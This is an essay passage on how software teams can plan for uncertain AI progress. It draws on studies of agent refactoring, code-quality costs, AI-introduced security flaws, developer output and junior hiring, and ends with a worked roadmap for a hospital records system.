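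Slow AI progress does the most damage to teams that keep taking on as much technical debt as the newest model can handle. *The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, on the blog One Happy Fellow, describes a cycle in which each new model repairs some of the old debt and lets the team add even more code. When models stop improving much, the team is left with millions of lines of code that neither people nor AI can understand, and no better model to fix them.

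### Code that nobody understands

Agents are much better at making repairs that someone has specified than at working out what needs repair. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. Refactorings reorganise code without changing what it does. The scores reflected whether the program still passed its tests and whether the agent had made the same kind of change as the original developers. With detailed instructions, the best agent scored almost 70%, but when told only which area to improve, no agent reached 8%.

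The tests used models from early 2026 and before, so later models may do better. An agent could also get a low score for a good solution that differs from the developers'. But the difference between the two results matters for anyone planning to take on technical debt. A team can write the instructions for a cheap repair if it knows what is wrong with its code, but not if it has lost track of the code.

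Thillen and colleagues also mention an attempt to have agents build a web browser, which went well at first but stalled because the agents could not extend the code they had written. Securosis' *AI Will Accelerate Your Tech Debt* adds that a team that cannot reason about its system cannot safely let AI rewrite large parts of it, because even small changes to a fragile system are risky.

Messy code also costs more when agents work on it. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 465 pull requests (proposed code changes that a team reviews before accepting). Four agents reviewed each change, and the fifth fixed the problems they found. The researchers repeated this with three language models and rated the code on a ten-point quality scale.

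Each extra point on the quality score was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, or 22% to 35% fewer between a typical bad score of 2.8 and a typical good one of 9.7. The reduction seems to come largely from smaller files, so a team would have to restructure its code to get it. The agents' own fixes left the median quality score unchanged. One researcher works for the company that sells the quality score, but the researchers published their analysis plan before the fixing agent ran.

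This interest rate is modest, and many teams could afford it if agents did all the work and computing kept getting cheaper. Changes that agents could not make at all would be a bigger problem for them.

### Security flaws and wrong data

Some shortcuts do harm long before anyone repairs them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used programs that detect known kinds of code problems to check about 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 public projects. The AI tools fixed slightly more maintainability problems than they introduced, which partly supports Duffield's argument. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

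Nearly 23% of the problems AI introduced were still in the latest version of the code, and the share was about the same for problems more than nine months old. Liu and colleagues tracked only AI-written changes, so their results don't show whether people would have done better. The scans also miss design mistakes, and about 14% of the problems in a checked sample were false alarms.

The main risk of delaying a security fix is an attack. If a flaw has a 2% chance each month of causing $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $20,000 a month. Even if the repair costs $10,000 today and would be free next month, the team should fix it now.

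Wrong data can be impossible to repair. If a program stores some drug doses in milligrams and others in micrograms without recording the unit, a future model may easily correct the program, but it cannot reliably determine which unit a nurse meant when entering "50" three years earlier.

### What present tools do to output

Two 2026 studies measured how AI coding tools affect different parts of software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output within a year in June 2025. It compared each developer's pull requests before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends.

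The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the typical request also got larger, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI itself caused a 46% rise. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase.

Reviewing became the bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review covered most of the difference. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

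*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder form of the same pattern across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

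Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that follows coding, and estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for it. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. If written code *X* and human work *H* count equally, and both start at 1, output is

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*^−3 + 0.5 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from their estimate of how easily *X* and *H* can replace each other. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%, close to the 26% gain that unlimited code would bring. Models that only write more code would therefore add almost nothing from here, but models that could take over review and testing might add a great deal.

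Neither study settles how AI will affect software that has been in use for years. In projects started since 2022, He and colleagues found a 44% gain, but in older ones they found only 12%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The older projects also used older technology, so age may not be the cause of the smaller gain. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software that companies build for internal use. Still, a team planning for ten years should not assume that gains on new code will continue as the code ages.

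### What happens if a team stops training juniors

Employers are hiring fewer young people in jobs that AI can partly do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

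AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as a description and note that the gap shrinks when they allow for education. A US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline for young workers. *The Capability Transfer* reports that employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, after saying in an earlier survey that they expected to hire fewer.

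A shortage of experienced developers would appear only years after whatever caused it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a junior developer who started in 2025 would not be ready for senior design work until 2030 to 2035. Some of that training will have been unnecessary if AI can do the work by then, but a team that still needs a senior developer will not be able to train one in a few months.

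Suppose a team is deciding whether to hire two junior developers. For five years, each would cost $30,000 a year more in pay and supervision than their work is worth, or $300,000 in total for both. The training would be wasted if AI can replace senior developers by then, but if it can't, not having hired the two would cost the team $750,000 in delays and higher pay for recruits.

If the team had to commit to all five years, training would be worthwhile when the chance of AI falling short was above 40%. If the team could tell after one year that AI would succeed, it could move the juniors to other work and lose only $60,000, so training would be worthwhile above a 12% chance. If finding out took three years, the threshold would be 29%. These figures are invented and leave out juniors who move to competitors, but they show why stopping all training is the riskier choice, since a team can end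 a training programme quickly but needs years to rebuild one.

The risk also depends on what other companies do. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models companies that respond to a rise in productivity by freezing junior hiring and may then swing between too few juniors and too many. If many employers freeze junior hiring at the same time, they may later compete for the same few senior developers.

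*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a different loss, that of the unwritten skills juniors learn by working beside experts. When AI takes over part of the juniors' work, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer juniors, so some juniors learn from weaker experts. Growth can then slow even if total junior employment stays the same. The result reverses if AI lets each expert supervise enough additional juniors. Both models are theoretical, and no one has yet tracked which mentors juniors have lost or gained.

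Juniors also have to learn while they use AI. In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not work significantly faster. But in a trial described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an assistant raised people's scores on later tests taken without AI, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In both trials, people who used AI to help them understand did better than those who let it do the work, but they chose how to use it, so that choice may not have caused the difference.

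Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same code with AI and learn very different amounts, so a manager cannot tell from finished work how much a junior has learned. A team could occasionally ask juniors to find a fault or explain a change without AI. This also checks whether anyone would understand the system if the expected tools did not arrive.

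### A roadmap that states its assumptions

A roadmap is a plan of what a team will build and when. If it depends on an unstated forecast of AI, the team may not notice when the forecast fails. Assumption-based planning, which the American research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, addresses this problem. Planners write down their assumptions and decide in advance which events, called signposts, would show that one is failing.

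A software team can start by asking how long each commitment will last and how hard it would be to reverse. It can base a cheap, short commitment, such as a one-year subscription to a coding tool, on its best guess about AI progress. A long commitment that is hard to reverse should work whether progress is fast or slow. Duration alone is a poor guide because some quick decisions, such as deleting old records, are also hard to reverse.

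An assumption about AI progress has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A team can measure whether "by June 2029, an agent will complete 90% of our routine changes without correction" has come true, but people will disagree about "AI will be much better by 2029". The team should also name the person who checks the assumption and choose a signpost that would warn them early enough to act. If changing suppliers takes six months, a warning three months ahead is too late.

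One measure is rarely enough. The company that He and colleagues studied had a clear target and a deadline, and it measured progress by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. That number showed the rise in output but not the decline in human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well. Similarly, a team could choose to revisit its staffing plan on the basis of productivity figures only if defects have not increased.

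AI also lets teams delay some decisions. *Agents and Acquiring Debt* argues that because agents make prototypes easy to build, a team can try several designs before committing to one. This works best for decisions that a prototype can test within weeks, and less well for staffing, where the results take years to appear.

### A hospital records system from 2027 to 2037

Suppose a hospital group is planning a records system that it expects to use for ten years. Twelve people would maintain it without AI. The roadmap could record four of its main decisions like this:

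| Decision | Hard to change for | Assumption about AI | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Store data in a published standard format** | Decades | None | Regulators or other hospitals adopt a different standard |
| **Use a common programming language** | About ten years | AI cannot yet translate the whole system safely | An agent translates one complete module, passes every test and costs less than a fifth of the usual price |
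| **Let AI draft discharge summaries for doctors to check** | One to two years | A model at least as good as today's will stay available | The supplier announces the model's retirement, the price doubles, or a new model makes half as many errors |
| **Keep eleven people, including two juniors** | One year for the budget, five to ten for skills | Each person completes about 10% more work with AI | The gain exceeds 30% for a year without more defects, or disappears |

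The data will outlast the software, since doctors may need a child's vaccination record decades later. The hospital should choose a format that other systems can read, such as the health-data standard FHIR, and keep original values, units and dates. It should also record which notes were drafted by AI, and by which model, in case someone later finds a fault in that model.

Better AI might make it cheap to convert the data to another format, but the hospital should not count on this. If a model converts ten million records with 99.9% accuracy, 10,000 will be wrong. If a random sample of 3,000 converted records contained no errors, the error rate would probably be below 0.1%, but almost 10,000 records could still be wrong.

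A system's programming language is easier to change than its data, but people can still be stuck with one for a long time. Massachusetts General Hospital developed the language MUMPS in the 1960s, and some large hospital record systems still use its descendants. Choosing a common language makes it easier to find staff if progress is slow, and gives AI plenty of examples to learn from if progress is fast. Every two years, a hospital could test how well AI translates its code into another language, using a module that does not affect treatment, such as room booking.

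The AI features should be the easiest part to replace. Doctors must still be able to see allergies and order drugs when the model is unavailable, so those functions should not depend on it. The hospital should not promise in a contract that by 2030 AI will file summaries without a doctor's approval. It can allow that later for simple cases if a model passes the hospital's own tests. One sign of a slowdown discussed earlier is that the time horizon's doubling time stays above seven months for a year. If that happens, the hospital should remove features from its plans that need a much better model.

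The team size depends heavily on which evidence the hospital uses. If it expected productivity to rise as much as code changes did in the study by Demirer and colleagues, it would divide twelve by 2.8 and hire five people. It would hire ten based on the rise in releases, and eleven based on the 12% gain on older projects in the study by He and colleagues. Hiring eleven costs more at first, but the hospital can let the team shrink as people leave if the gains turn out larger.

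The hospital should also set a minimum staffing level that does not depend on productivity. For example, at least two people should be able to explain and repair the drug-ordering part of the system without AI. If only one can, the hospital should train another before it cuts the team, even if agents complete most of the routine work.
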